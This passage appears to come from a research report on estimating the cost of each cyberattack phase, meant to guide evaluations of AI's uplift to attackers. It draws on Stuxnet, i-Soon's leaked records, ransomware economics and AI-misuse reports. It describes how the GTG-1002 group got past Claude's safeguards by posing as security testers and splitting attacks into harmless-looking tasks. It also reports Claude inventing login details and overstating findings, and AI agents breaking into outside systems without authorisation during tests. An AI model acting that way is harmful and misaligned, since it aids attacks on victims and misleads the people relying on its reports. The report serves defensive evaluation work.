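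| Actions on objectives | Automatic sabotage. Unknown, probably low | Spying on about 100 organisations. Estimated at $6.6 million | Automatic destruction. Unknown, probably low |
| Whole campaign | Estimated at $4.7 million to $1 billion | Estimated at $6.8 million | Unknown |

The estimates in different columns aren't comparable. The Stuxnet figures are estimates of what the original attackers spent, while the SolarWinds figures are experts' estimates of what it would take to repeat the attack.

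### Reused and sunk costs

Israel had built its Dimona nuclear site decades before Stuxnet, so the site was a sunk cost, meaning money already spent that can't be recovered. Testing there added only the cost of the tests. A group without a nuclear site would have to budget for one or give up on the attack.

Whether to count such costs depends on what the weights are for. An evaluator should include the full cost of the test site when studying what stops a newcomer from attempting a campaign like Stuxnet, but leave it out when estimating how much AI would save the original attackers on their next operation, because they already have one.

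Leaked tools become free for everyone. EternalBlue may have cost the NSA $500,000 or more, but attackers have been able to use it for free since it leaked in April 2017. An AI model that could have developed EternalBlue from scratch would save a criminal nothing on that exploit today, though it might save them a great deal on one that hasn't leaked.

### Costs that belong to no single phase

Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. The attackers wanted the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns. Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) quotes him as adding that the bulk of this went into the early version. (Malone's 25% for secrecy is a separate matter. It pays for keeping the project secret at home, not for disguising its effects at Natanz.)

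The programmers did the hiding work during weaponization, but its purpose was to protect the last phase. For example, if Langner's $10 million consisted of $5 million for hiding, $4 million for other weaponization and $1 million for everything else, weaponization would be 90% of the cost with the hiding included and 40% without it.

One person can also serve several phases. According to the report Cluley discusses, a Dutch agent got into Natanz while working for a company that installed equipment there. Cluley points out that such a person could both collect information about the plant and bring in the malware. The cost of the agent's salary, training and cover story would then belong to both reconnaissance and delivery, and any split between them would be arbitrary.

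Some costs are shared between campaigns. The Times of Israel's *Mutually assured cyber destruction?* describes Stuxnet as a small part of Nitro Zeus, a much larger American programme against Iran that reportedly cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Some of the intelligence gathered for one was presumably used for the other. Attackers also used M.E.Doc to spread different ransomware in May 2017, so only part of the cost of that break-in may belong to NotPetya.

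Reporting shared costs separately is more honest than forcing them into phases. An evaluator can then calculate the weights twice, assigning the shared costs to a different phase each time, and see whether the choice of tests changes.

### Original cost and replication cost

The expert survey included Stuxnet, so it allows a rough check on the other estimates. If the survey's published averages cover all thirteen attacks, its estimates for the twelve other than SolarWinds total about $4.1 million, and its estimate for Stuxnet alone must be lower. Even Malone's estimate for Stuxnet is higher than that total, and Slayton's is at least 49 times as high.

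Part of the reason is that the experts, unlike the original attackers, already knew what had worked. Someone repeating Stuxnet from a description would also start with much of the intelligence that Slayton considers its greatest expense. The survey's totals may cover only labour, which would leave out test equipment.

Langner expects copycats to spend less for other reasons. They may not care about hiding the damage, and skipping that work would remove more than half of the development cost. They can also choose easier targets. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, so an engineer who knows one plant already knows much about the next. He argues that copying Stuxnet's methods for such targets doesn't take the resources of a state, although developing Stuxnet did.

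Replication costs are therefore the better basis for judging whether AI could help more people repeat known attacks. But they would understate the value of a model that could work out a new attack on an unfamiliar plant, because they leave out most of the search for an attack that works.

Security exercises, in which one team attacks and another defends, could in principle be used to measure replication costs. In 2015 Slayton asked an organiser of the NSA's annual exercise how many attempts a successful break-in took. He told her that they didn't collect this because recording every attempt would distract the attackers, and that the exercises weren't realistic enough to provide good data anyway. Recording the hours spent on each phase would be less of a burden than counting attempts, but it wouldn't make the exercises more realistic.

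## How do costs differ between espionage, ransomware and hacktivism?

Spies, ransomware crews and hacktivists put their time and money into different phases. At i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for the government, the costly work seems to include winning the trust of individual targets and sorting the stolen data. Ransomware crews often get their access and malware from other criminals and do most of their own work inside the victim's network. Hacktivists, who attack for a political cause, often just flood a website with traffic, which skips most of the kill chain. The evidence is best for espionage because i-Soon's records are public.

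### i-Soon's staff and revenue

In February 2024, someone posted i-Soon's internal documents on GitHub. The leak contained more than 570 files, images and chat messages, including staff lists, price lists and contract books, according to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series of reports by Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV. HarfangLab, a French security company, reports in *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* that researchers have linked details in the files to known hacking campaigns. Many of the files are sales documents, though, so they may contain exaggerations.

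*Same Same, but Different* (Bernsen, 2024) reports that the staff lists contain about 130 names. In a presentation, the company advertises more than 70 people in hacking teams, split into a research group, three groups that break into networks and a support group. But one engineer complained in 2022 that only four or five people in the department could break into a network. If so, those few people's time may have limited the company more than its wage bill suggests.

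i-Soon's chief executive claimed revenue of 70 million yuan ($9.7 million) for 2021. That is about $75,000 per name on the staff lists, or $300 per human-day. If the company covered its costs, it can't have spent much more than that on the average employee. The American charges against i-Soon's staff, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, put the revenue in the tens of millions of dollars. Even $20 million would come to only about $615 per human-day, far below the $2,000 used for the expert survey.

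Cheap labour changes the phase weights when an attacker also makes purchases. Suppose an attack takes 50 human-days and $15,000 of purchased tools. The tools are 13% of the total cost if labour costs $2,000 a day, and half if it costs $300 a day.

### What i-Soon charged

The first, third and fourth prices below come from the Star Tribune, the second from the indictment and the last from the BfV:

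| What the customer bought | Price |
|---|---|
| Access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police | Less than $15,000 |
| One hacked e-mail inbox | About $10,000–75,000 |
| Software for disinformation campaigns and for hacking accounts on X | $100,000 |
| Personal information behind social media accounts | $278,000 |
| Any of 22 products for police and security agencies | ¥30,000–800,000 (about €3,500–103,000) |

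The price of an inbox doesn't show what it cost to break into one. At $300 a day, that price would pay for 33 to 250 human-days, but the actual work could have taken far less or far more. In October 2017, according to the indictment, i-Soon sent phishing e-mails to more than a hundred accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and the attack failed. The company had to cover such failures with income from its successes. When it broke into the mail server of an American religious organisation, it gained access to about 200 e-mail addresses, which at $10,000 per inbox would have been worth $2 million if customers had wanted them all.

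i-Soon sold access, data theft and analysis as different levels of service, and the indictment says that it charged extra for analysis. The kill chain has no phase for analysing stolen data. If a spy agency pays $20,000 for a set of e-mails and another $20,000 for someone to make sense of them, phase weights that stop at the theft cover only half of what it spends.

Analysing stolen data may even have been harder than collecting it. HarfangLab concludes that processing data was i-Soon's main problem, because so many of its products sort and search stolen documents. This evidence is indirect, since a company's products reflect what customers will buy as well as what the company finds difficult. For example, the catalogue contains no exploits, but that doesn't mean exploits are easy to develop.

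### Exploits and staying hidden

i-Soon appears to have spent little on developing exploits. It advertised a "zero-day vulnerability arsenal", according to the indictment, but HarfangLab believes that it had no exploit developers of its own. Bernsen describes how it obtained a vulnerability in QQ, a Chinese messaging service, from a competitor and paid for each use. Its founders also talked about flaws that researchers had demonstrated at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. China's police ministry passed these on to some provinces, but only as early demonstrations. The founders decided to wait until somebody else had turned them into reliable exploits.

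Other companies and the state therefore bore much of the cost of weaponization. Whether to count that cost, like the cost of Stuxnet's test site, depends on what the weights are for.

i-Soon gained access mainly through phishing, which took work for each victim. The company's rules banned mass mailings and required employees to correspond with a target before trying to gain access. This adds labour to the delivery phase, which accounted for only 8% of the cost in the expert survey.

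The cost of staying hidden is harder to isolate. The BfV found "anti-tracing" contracts in i-Soon's books, along with an anonymisation service that customers had to license for at least a year. Such a licence is another cost shared across phases.

i-Soon was also careless, and employees named victims in their chats. More capable spies put much more effort into hiding. Kutscher describes groups that write custom malware for network devices that ordinary security software can't monitor, so that it survives reboots and standard clean-up. TrendAI examined data leaked from the workstation of a hacker who was probably aligned with China. It included custom malware and tools for testing against particular security products, but also much free software, which TrendAI takes as a sign of limited resources. Hiding may therefore be a small overhead for one spy and the largest expense for another, as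 Langner thinks it was for Stuxnet's developers.

Records of hours worked would reveal more about these cost differences than prices can. Files leaked in 2025 from APT35, an Iranian state group, include monthly reports in which operators list their hours, completed tasks and phishing success rates, according to DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025). DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* explains that the group also logged its server costs in euros. If the reports tie the hours to tasks, a researcher could assign both to phases and calculate each phase's share of the cost from an attacker's own records.

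### How buying a service changes the cost of a phase

An attacker needs skill and time to carry out a phase alone, but only money to buy the result. The BfV found a chat about the rising price of login details for the FBI's networks, which suggests that i-Soon sometimes bought access instead of carrying out the early phases itself. The company also sold software that let customers with little training do work that would otherwise take an expert.

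Criminals can buy access to a company's network from an initial access broker. Advertised prices have often been between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars, although access to a large company can cost far more. Suppose a crew would need 20 human-days to break into a network, at $300 a day. Buying access from a broker for $2,000 would cut the cost of getting in from $6,000 to $2,000, and the crew would no longer need anyone who knows how to break in. The broker can charge less because it breaks into many networks with the same tools.

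An AI model that halved the crew's own work would only cut the cost of doing it to $3,000, so the crew would still buy from the broker and save nothing. For attackers with access to a market, an evaluator should therefore compare the cost of doing the work with the model's help to the market price. The model might still help the broker, and competition between brokers could then lower that price.

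Ready-made access from a broker is more useful to a ransomware crew, which can choose among many victims, than to a spy who wants one particular ministry. The broker may not have access to that ministry in stock, and asking for the ministry by name could reveal the operation.

### Ransomware

Kutscher reports that 30% of the ransomware operations Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with an earlier compromise, double the share in 2024 and three times the share across all intrusions. Another group had often gained the initial access, but not all of the ransomware crews paid a broker for it. Some work with regular partners, and these partnerships cut the median hand-off to 22 seconds.

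Attackers often get their malware from somebody else too. Most commonly, an operator maintains the ransomware and the payment site, and affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom. American prosecutors said in 2024 that the developer of LockBit, one of the largest such schemes, typically took 20% and left the affiliate the rest. American agencies wrote in 2021 that Conti probably paid the people who deployed its ransomware a wage instead, and chats leaked from the group in 2022 show that it ran a regular payroll. Wages are due even if an attack fails, while an operator who takes a 20% share gets nothing if the victim refuses to pay.

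The cost of weaponization therefore depends on the size of the ransom. In the invented example below, an affiliate buys access to ten networks at $2,000 each and spends ten human-days in each, at $300 a day. One victim pays.

| Cost to the affiliate | If the ransom is $100,000 | If the ransom is $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to ten networks | $20,000 (29%) | $20,000 (13%) |
| Work inside the networks | $30,000 (43%) | $30,000 (20%) |
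| Operator's 20% | $20,000 (29%) | $100,000 (67%) |

The affiliate and the operator do the same work in both cases. The operator's share more than doubles only because the victim paid more. That share also covers the payment site, which is not part of weaponization. Better weights would use only what the affiliate must spend before any ransom arrives, which here is 40% for access and 60% for work inside the networks. The operator's share should be counted separately, when calculating whether the attack is profitable.

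The work inside the network has probably grown. Kutscher describes crews that now target backups, the systems that manage user accounts and the software that runs a company's virtual machines, so that the victim can't recover without paying. These are extra tasks in the last phase. Mandiant counts how often crews do these tasks but not how many hours they take, so the high cost of this phase is an inference.

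### Hacktivism

A denial-of-service attack sends a website more traffic than it can handle. The attacker doesn't have to enter the victim's network, so exploitation and installation don't happen there, and there is no backdoor to control. Reconnaissance may consist of finding the website's address. Delivery and actions on objectives are the same event, because the arriving traffic itself does the damage.

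i-Soon used both kinds of attack on one victim. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it temporarily shut down the website of a New York newspaper with a flood of traffic in December 2016. By May 2017, it had also stolen e-mails from the newspaper's chief editor, for which it did have to get into an account. i-Soon is a contractor, not a hacktivist group, but the flood would have needed the same phases whoever launched it.

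Some of the work in the missing phases still happens, because attackers often send the traffic from computers they have hacked, and somebody had to break into those first. A customer who rents the attack pays for a share of that work, since the seller spreads its cost over many customers. In May 2025, the European police agency Europol announced arrests over six services that would knock a website offline for as little as €10, about a thousandth of the price of i-Soon's cheapest inbox.

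Hacktivists can also rely on volunteers. Bernsen traces part of China's hacking industry to patriotic hackers who defaced American websites in 2001, and mentions a university student who ran denial-of-service attacks on US Defense Department websites in 2006. Volunteers' time doesn't appear in any budget, but a group still has to recruit them and keep them interested. Europol estimated that NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group it acted against in July 2025, had more than 4,000 supporters. The group paid participants in cryptocurrency and had built a network of several hundred servers. For a group of this size, the main cost is probably maintaining enough traffic to overwhelm well-defended websites.

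Some hacktivists break into networks to steal and publish documents. They need most phases of the kill chain, so their costs should be more like those of a small espionage operation.

### Five levels of operational capacity

The motive alone doesn't determine the scale of an attack. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND sort operations by the resources behind them. They define five levels of operational capacity:

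| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

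The budgets each cover one operation and exclude infrastructure the attacker already has. At level 5, this can mean infrastructure and access a state has built up over decades. The figures are also definitions, so they don't show what attackers have actually spent.

A rented denial-of-service attack fits level 1. Murray and colleagues place one of their ransomware models at level 3 and an attack that disrupts infrastructure at level 4. Espionage covers a wider range. Buying access to an inbox from i-Soon falls within the level 3 budget, although the customer is a state. SolarWinds would be level 4 by the expert survey's estimate of $6.8 million, but level 5 if Microsoft's estimate of 1,000 engineers is right. Stuxnet would be level 5 if it cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

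The levels were designed for deciding how much protection something needs, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* reuses them for this. They set a total for each operation without dividing it into phases, so they can't supply phase weights. An evaluator can still use them to decide which attackers need separate weights. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether AI helped low-level or high-level attackers more, so an evaluator can't safely test for just one end of the scale.

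### Costliest phases for each attacker

| Attacker | Costliest phases | Phases that cost little | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage contractor | Delivery, actions on objectives, and analysis after the theft | Weaponization, when others supply the exploits | Moderate. Comes from the company's own records, but they give prices, not hours |
| Major state operation | Reconnaissance for Stuxnet, actions on objectives for SolarWinds | Differs by operation | Weak. Outsiders' estimates disagree widely |
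| Ransomware affiliate | Actions on objectives | Reconnaissance to exploitation, when someone else has already broken in | Moderate for how often that happens, weak for costs |
| Hacktivist using denial of service | Actions on objectives, mainly keeping up the traffic | Exploitation and installation barely exist | Strong for the missing phases, weak for costs |

The average shares from the expert survey fit none of these attackers well. Weaponization gets 36%, although i-Soon left most exploit development to others and an affiliate may pay for malware only after a victim has paid. Exploitation, installation, and command and control together get 19%, but someone who rents a denial-of-service attack does none of these. Actions on objectives gets 18%, but it accounts for 60% of the affiliate's up-front cost in the example above.

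Averaging the profiles would not fix this. If getting in accounts for 40% of a ransomware affiliate's up-front cost and none of a hacktivist's, the average is 20%, which is too low for the affiliate and too high for the hacktivist.

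## What do records of AI misuse show about costly phases?

AI companies have records of what attackers ask their models to do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned and found that attackers most often wanted help with writing malware and hiding it. That seems to fit the expert survey, in which weaponization had the highest average cost share. But attackers also use AI for cheap tasks that it does well, and may avoid it for expensive tasks where it fails. Misuse records are therefore weak evidence of what each phase costs, though they are good evidence of where attackers use AI.

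### What AI companies can see

An AI company can examine the requests sent to its models and the models' answers. It can group the requests by account and sometimes link several accounts to one operation. If the attacker lets the model run commands, the company may be able to follow much of the intrusion step by step. It can't see work the attacker does by hand or with another company's model.

Google can also draw on Mandiant's investigations of breaches. The May edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a zero-day exploit that criminals planned to use on many victims. Google is highly confident that they developed it with AI, partly because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini, so Gemini's records alone would probably not have revealed the exploit.

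### The 12,000 instances behind DeepMind's framework

For their evaluation framework, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 instances of AI misuse collected by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. They describe the underlying dataset as Gemini activity by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. (Flynn and colleagues instead write of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks "in 20 countries", which could be misread as the location of the victims.)

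Rodriguez and colleagues don't define an instance, so it could be a single request, a conversation or a longer task. It need not be an attack, since their examples include brainstorming ideas for a publicity campaign and looking into a text-encoding problem in a file-sharing program.

The definition of an instance matters because some groups send far more requests than others. Google Threat Intelligence Group later saw one North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits. If every prompt counted as an instance, one such group could make up a large part of a set of 12,000.

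The framework sorts 30 examples of misuse by kill-chain phase:

| Phase | Examples listed |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 |
| Weaponization | 4 |
| Delivery and exploitation (combined) | 7 |
| Installation | 4 |
| Command and control | 5 |
| Actions on objectives | 3 |

These are illustrations, so they don't show that reconnaissance was more common than weaponization. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't publish a count of instances for each phase or any rules for sorting them into phases. One task, reverse-engineering security software, appears under both reconnaissance and the combined delivery and exploitation category. Their only frequency chart covers techniques within reconnaissance. Outsiders therefore can't compare the 12,000 instances with the cost shares from the expert survey.

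### How the seven attack types were chosen

Rodriguez and colleagues used the instances to help choose seven attack types, which they call archetypes:

| Archetype | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Tricks people into giving access or information | Democratic National Committee leak (2016) |
| Malware | Runs harmful software on the victim's machines | WannaCry (2017) |
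| Denial of service | Overwhelms a service with traffic | Dyn (2016) |
| Man-in-the-middle | Secretly intercepts communication between two parties | Superfish (2015) |
| SQL injection | Slips database commands into a website's input | TalkTalk (2015) |
| Zero-day attack | Exploits a flaw unknown to the software's maker | Stuxnet (2010) |
| Cross-site scripting | Plants a harmful script in a web page | Roundcube (2024) |

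They chose the seven attack types by three criteria: how common a type is, how much harm it can do, and how likely it is to benefit from AI. The misuse instances informed the third criterion most directly. For the other two, the team also drew on Mandiant's breach data and a list of major incidents from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. They published no scores for the criteria, so it's unclear whether any type made the list only because of the 12,000 instances. Most of the seven would probably appear on any list of common attacks.

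The third criterion makes sense for finding dangerous uses of AI, but it favours attacks where AI already looked useful, so the basket can't show how much AI lowers the cost of cyberattacks in general. The published list of bottlenecks also covers only six of the seven types, leaving out cross-site scripting.

### Misuse sorted by ATT&CK tactic

Guru and colleagues published the kind of figures that DeepMind's framework lacks. They summarised the activity of accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and matched the summaries to ATT&CK, which gave 13,873 observed actions. They included only accounts with enough detail to match, so an attacker who asked two vague questions about a target would probably not appear in the data.

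| What the attackers used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences, in any way | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement, privilege escalation (gaining more control over a system), exfiltration (getting data out) and impact (damage or disruption) together made up only 8.7% of actions. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use AI more in the early stages of an attack than after they get inside a network.

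The figure for data collection complicates this, because more than half of the accounts were labeled as using AI to collect data from a victim's machine, which belongs to the last phase of the kill chain. One likely explanation is that the labels often describe what a piece of software is for, not when the attacker used AI. Someone who asks a model to write a hidden password stealer could get labels for malware development, disguise and data collection, although all of this work takes place during weaponization. To measure AI use by phase, an evaluator would have to know what stage the attack had reached at the time of each request.

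The product also affects the mix of tasks. About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it isn't surprising that so many of them wrote software. Google finds that attackers' most common use of AI is research and troubleshooting, the same as for ordinary users. The two companies may attract different attackers, or the same attackers may use different models for different tasks.

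### Reports that describe cases

Most other misuse reports describe selected cases and trends. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported in November that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs. In February 2026, the group described productivity gains in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development. By September, its cases included a campaign in which a team of AI agents could steal thousands of login details in six hours, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). People were still involved in the attacks, and many techniques were still being tested.

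Google's November 2026 edition deals more directly with a costly phase. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that attackers now use AI agents to compare software before and after a patch, identify the flaw it fixes, and build an exploit for that flaw. This automates part of weaponization, but not the search for an unknown flaw. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale.

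OpenAI's and Microsoft's reports show a similar pattern. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, a count that includes influence operations and scams as well as hacking. It said attackers were mainly using AI to speed up familiar methods. In February 2024, Microsoft described how five state-linked groups had used OpenAI's models. It sorted the uses into categories such as reconnaissance and scripting, but gave examples for each group instead of counting requests.

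### GTG-1002: what the AI did and what people decided

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

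The group had built a framework that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. The operators claimed to be security company employees testing defences, and each task looked legitimate by itself. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security-testing programs, so the group apparently spent little on custom malware. Its development work went into connecting these tools to Claude.

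Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made three further kinds of decision:

- whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation
- whether to use stolen login details to move further into a network
- which data to take and keep

Anthropic gives working times for two examples:

| Work | Claude | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| From scanning a target to exploring its internal network | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
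| Extracting and sorting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

In these examples, the human's share of the combined time was about 1% to 14%. Anthropic puts people's share of the total effort at 10–20%, which may include work the examples leave out, such as choosing targets. Anthropic doesn't say whether it measured effort in hours, requests or completed tasks.

None of these figures measures a share of an attack's cost. Claude's hours are machine time, and Anthropic doesn't report how long a person would have needed for the same tasks. The 80–90% figure also seems to leave out the work of building the framework, which the group could spread over all 30 targets.

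Claude's mistakes also created extra work for the operators, who had to check its results carefully. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers the need for this checking an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outside experts questioned the evidence. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised the lack of indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that other defenders can search for. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often refuses or misleads other users.

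The missing indicators make it hard for outsiders to check the account, and the 80–90% figure rests on Anthropic's analysis of its own logs. Their absence doesn't show that the campaign was invented, and common open-source tools may leave few distinctive traces. Anthropic's two descriptions of the campaign also differ slightly. The original report lists downloading a database among Claude's autonomous actions, while Guru and colleagues write that people directed the final download.

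### Whole operations in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations in which AI worked inside victims' networks, and gives indicators of compromise for several of them. One criminal group took about three hours to get from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems. A lone hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14.

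These cases can be reconciled with the 6.5% for lateral movement in the account study if most attackers still use AI mainly for preparation while a few use it for almost everything. Anthropic chose the cases because they were the most notable and novel, and says that they aren't typical. They also run to August 2026, five months after the account study ended.

One case is directly relevant to how much labor weaponization takes. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents search the software of network devices for flaws. In one month, a single workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days. Under the rough assumption used earlier for exploit prices, a person would have needed 60 working days to find each one. If a dozen were real, the agents replaced 720 human-days of searching. Anthropic doesn't say how many were real, so the true figure could be much lower.

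### Why frequent use doesn't mean high cost

Even a perfect record of AI use could give the wrong order of costs. Suppose 1,000 attackers need the following two tasks at different rates, and AI halves the time for everyone who uses it:

| | Writing phishing e-mails | Finding a new vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Human-days per attacker without AI | 1 | 60 |
| Attackers who need the task | 600 | 50 |
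| Share of them who use AI | 80% | 40% |
| Attackers in the record | 480 | 20 |
| Human-days saved in total | 240 | 600 |

Phishing appears 24 times as often in this invented record, but AI saves far more work on finding vulnerabilities. An evaluator who weighted phases by the number of attackers would wrongly focus most of the tests on phishing.

A task may be common in records of AI misuse because AI is already good at it. Guru and colleagues found 12% less capability development and 8.9% more account discovery (finding out what user accounts exist on a system) in the second half of their year of data than in the first. The cost of doing these tasks without AI presumably changed little in six months, while AI models improved considerably. Better models are therefore a more plausible cause of the shift than changing costs, although a different mix of attackers or better detection could also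 have caused it.

A model is more likely to answer requests that look harmless, which encourages attackers to make more of them, but the company is less likely to notice and record them as misuse. GTG-1002 relied on this when it split its attacks into innocent-looking tasks.

Attackers may also use AI because it costs them nothing. The lone hacktivist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen access keys, so the keys' owners paid for it. An attacker who doesn't pay for AI has no reason to save it for expensive work.

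### Why rare use doesn't mean low cost

Costly phases are often difficult, so they may be where attackers try a model, get poor results and give up. GTG-1002's model invented login details, which shows how this could happen inside a network, although the later cases show that AI can now do much of the work there.

Many attackers also never need the later phases. A criminal who writes malware and sells it has no reason to move through a victim's network. For attackers who do get in, the first steps may already be quick without AI, since CrowdStrike measured an average breakout time of 29 minutes for criminals in 2025.

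Counting techniques can also make a major operation look small. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, while the median account in the study used 16, so two median accounts would add more to the total than GTG-1002, even if their owners never attacked anyone. Thirty actions are about 0.2% of the 13,873 in the study, and the count doesn't show how much work each one replaced.

### What data would separate the explanations

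AI companies may already have some of the data needed to tell these explanations apart:

| Possible explanation | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The phase is expensive | Human-days that similar attackers need without AI |
| AI is good or bad at the task | Success rates for each phase, from misuse logs or controlled tests |
| The request looks harmless | Refusal rates for each phase, and how often a reworded request works |
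| Few attackers need the phase | The number of attackers who reach it, with or without AI |
| AI costs the attacker nothing | Use through stolen keys, compared with paid use |

Human-days without AI are the most important of these measures for weighting the phases. They are also the hardest to get from an AI company's logs, which don't record work done without the company's AI. The expert survey could supply a first estimate if companies sorted their misuse records by the same seven phases. Success and refusal rates should be easier to publish, since they wouldn't reveal how any attack worked.

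Individual cases can also show which skills AI replaces. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. This case is better evidence that AI lowers the barrier to weaponization than a thousand coding requests from experienced programmers, who might have saved only a few minutes each.

During tests in 2026, AI agents broke into outside systems without authorisation. Their logs are unusually complete and could show how much machine time and how many failed attempts each phase took.

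## How do detection and reporting distort the data?

Evidence from real intrusions covers only the cases that somebody noticed, investigated and wrote down. Quiet intrusions and failed attempts are mostly missing, so the records probably understate how much attackers spend on hiding and on unsuccessful work. Evaluators can partly correct for this, but the neatest correction requires a number that hardly anyone knows.

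### From intrusion to dataset

Cases drop out at every step between an attack and a dataset:

| Step | What drops out | Likely effect on phase costs |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker tries to get in | Attempts that fail early | Hides reconnaissance, weaponization and delivery |
| The defender notices | Intrusions nobody has detected | Hides evasion work, mostly in weaponization, installation, and command and control |
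| The victim reports it or hires an investigator | Small firms, charities and victims who keep quiet | Hides cheap attacks that depend on delivery |
| The investigator reconstructs it | Dead ends and erased evidence | Hides reconnaissance and failed tries in any phase |
| A security company publishes it | Ordinary methods and obscure victims | Inflates weaponization |
| A researcher codes the report | Techniques that the report or the coder omits | Unclear |

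British figures give an idea of how many cases go unreported. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, sent 22 freedom-of-information requests to find out what operators of essential services had reported under the regulations, which cover serious disruptions. They found 30 cybersecurity reports for 2024, while the National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 significant or highly significant incidents in the year to August 2024.

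Dividing the 30 reports by 89 doesn't give a reporting rate, because the centre also covers organisations outside this law and five of the reports concern a single breach at one supplier. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) defines the rate an evaluator would want, the "reporting propensity", as the number of breaches reported in a period divided by the number that occurred. The number that occurred is usually unknown. Ali and Hicks cite an estimate that about 3% of incidents become public.

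Reporting rules also affect which kinds of attack appear in the data. All five cyberattacks that the English health service had to report in 2024 were ransomware, while espionage accounted for 5 of the 14 real attacks in that year's advisories from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its allies. The British law covers incidents that disrupt a service, so it leaves out espionage that only copies files. Weights based on the British reports would therefore favour the last phase, when attackers do destructive work.

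New disclosure laws can raise the number of recorded breaches even when attacks have not become more common. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) notes that recorded data breaches in the United States rose substantially after states began to require companies to disclose them.

### Attempts that fail

Survivorship bias arises when a dataset contains only the cases that got past an earlier obstacle. Suppose 100 attackers each spend ten human-days on reconnaissance. Sixty find no way in and give up, while the other 40 get in and spend ten more human-days each inside the network. In the records of those 40, reconnaissance is 50% of the work. Across all 100 attackers, it is 1,000 human-days out of 1,400, or 71%.

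The same thing happens with exploits that never work and e-mails that a filter blocks. A blocked e-mail leaves a trace, but defenders rarely investigate who sent it or how long the sender prepared.

Red teams, which attack an organisation with its permission, can help by recording the hours they spend on failed attempts. However, they don't have to hide from the police and often have a fixed amount of time, so their records are better evidence of the effort spent on failed attempts than of the effort spent on staying hidden.

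### Intrusions nobody notices

Suppose attackers spend 10% of their effort on evasion in 100 noisy intrusions and 50% in 100 stealthy ones. Defenders detect 80 of the noisy intrusions and 20 of the stealthy ones.

| | Noisy | Stealthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Effort spent on evasion | 10% | 50% | 30% on average |
| Chance of detection | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Detected intrusions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
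| Weight of each detected case | 1.25 | 5 | |
| Weighted number of cases | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The true average is 30%, but an investigator who sees only the detected cases would calculate:

(80 × 10% + 20 × 50%) / 100 = 18%

The remedy is to weight each detected case by the inverse of its chance of detection. A noisy case gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and a stealthy one gets 1/0.2, or 5. Each detected stealthy intrusion then also stands in for the four that nobody noticed:

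(80 × 1.25 × 10% + 20 × 5 × 50%) / (80 × 1.25 + 20 × 5) = 30%

The 20% detection rate for stealthy intrusions is difficult to calculate because it requires knowing how many there were, including the ones nobody detected. If the evaluator guesses 10% instead, the corrected average is about 37%, and a guess of 40% gives about 23%. If defenders never detect some kind of intrusion, weighting can't correct for the omission because there are no cases to weight.

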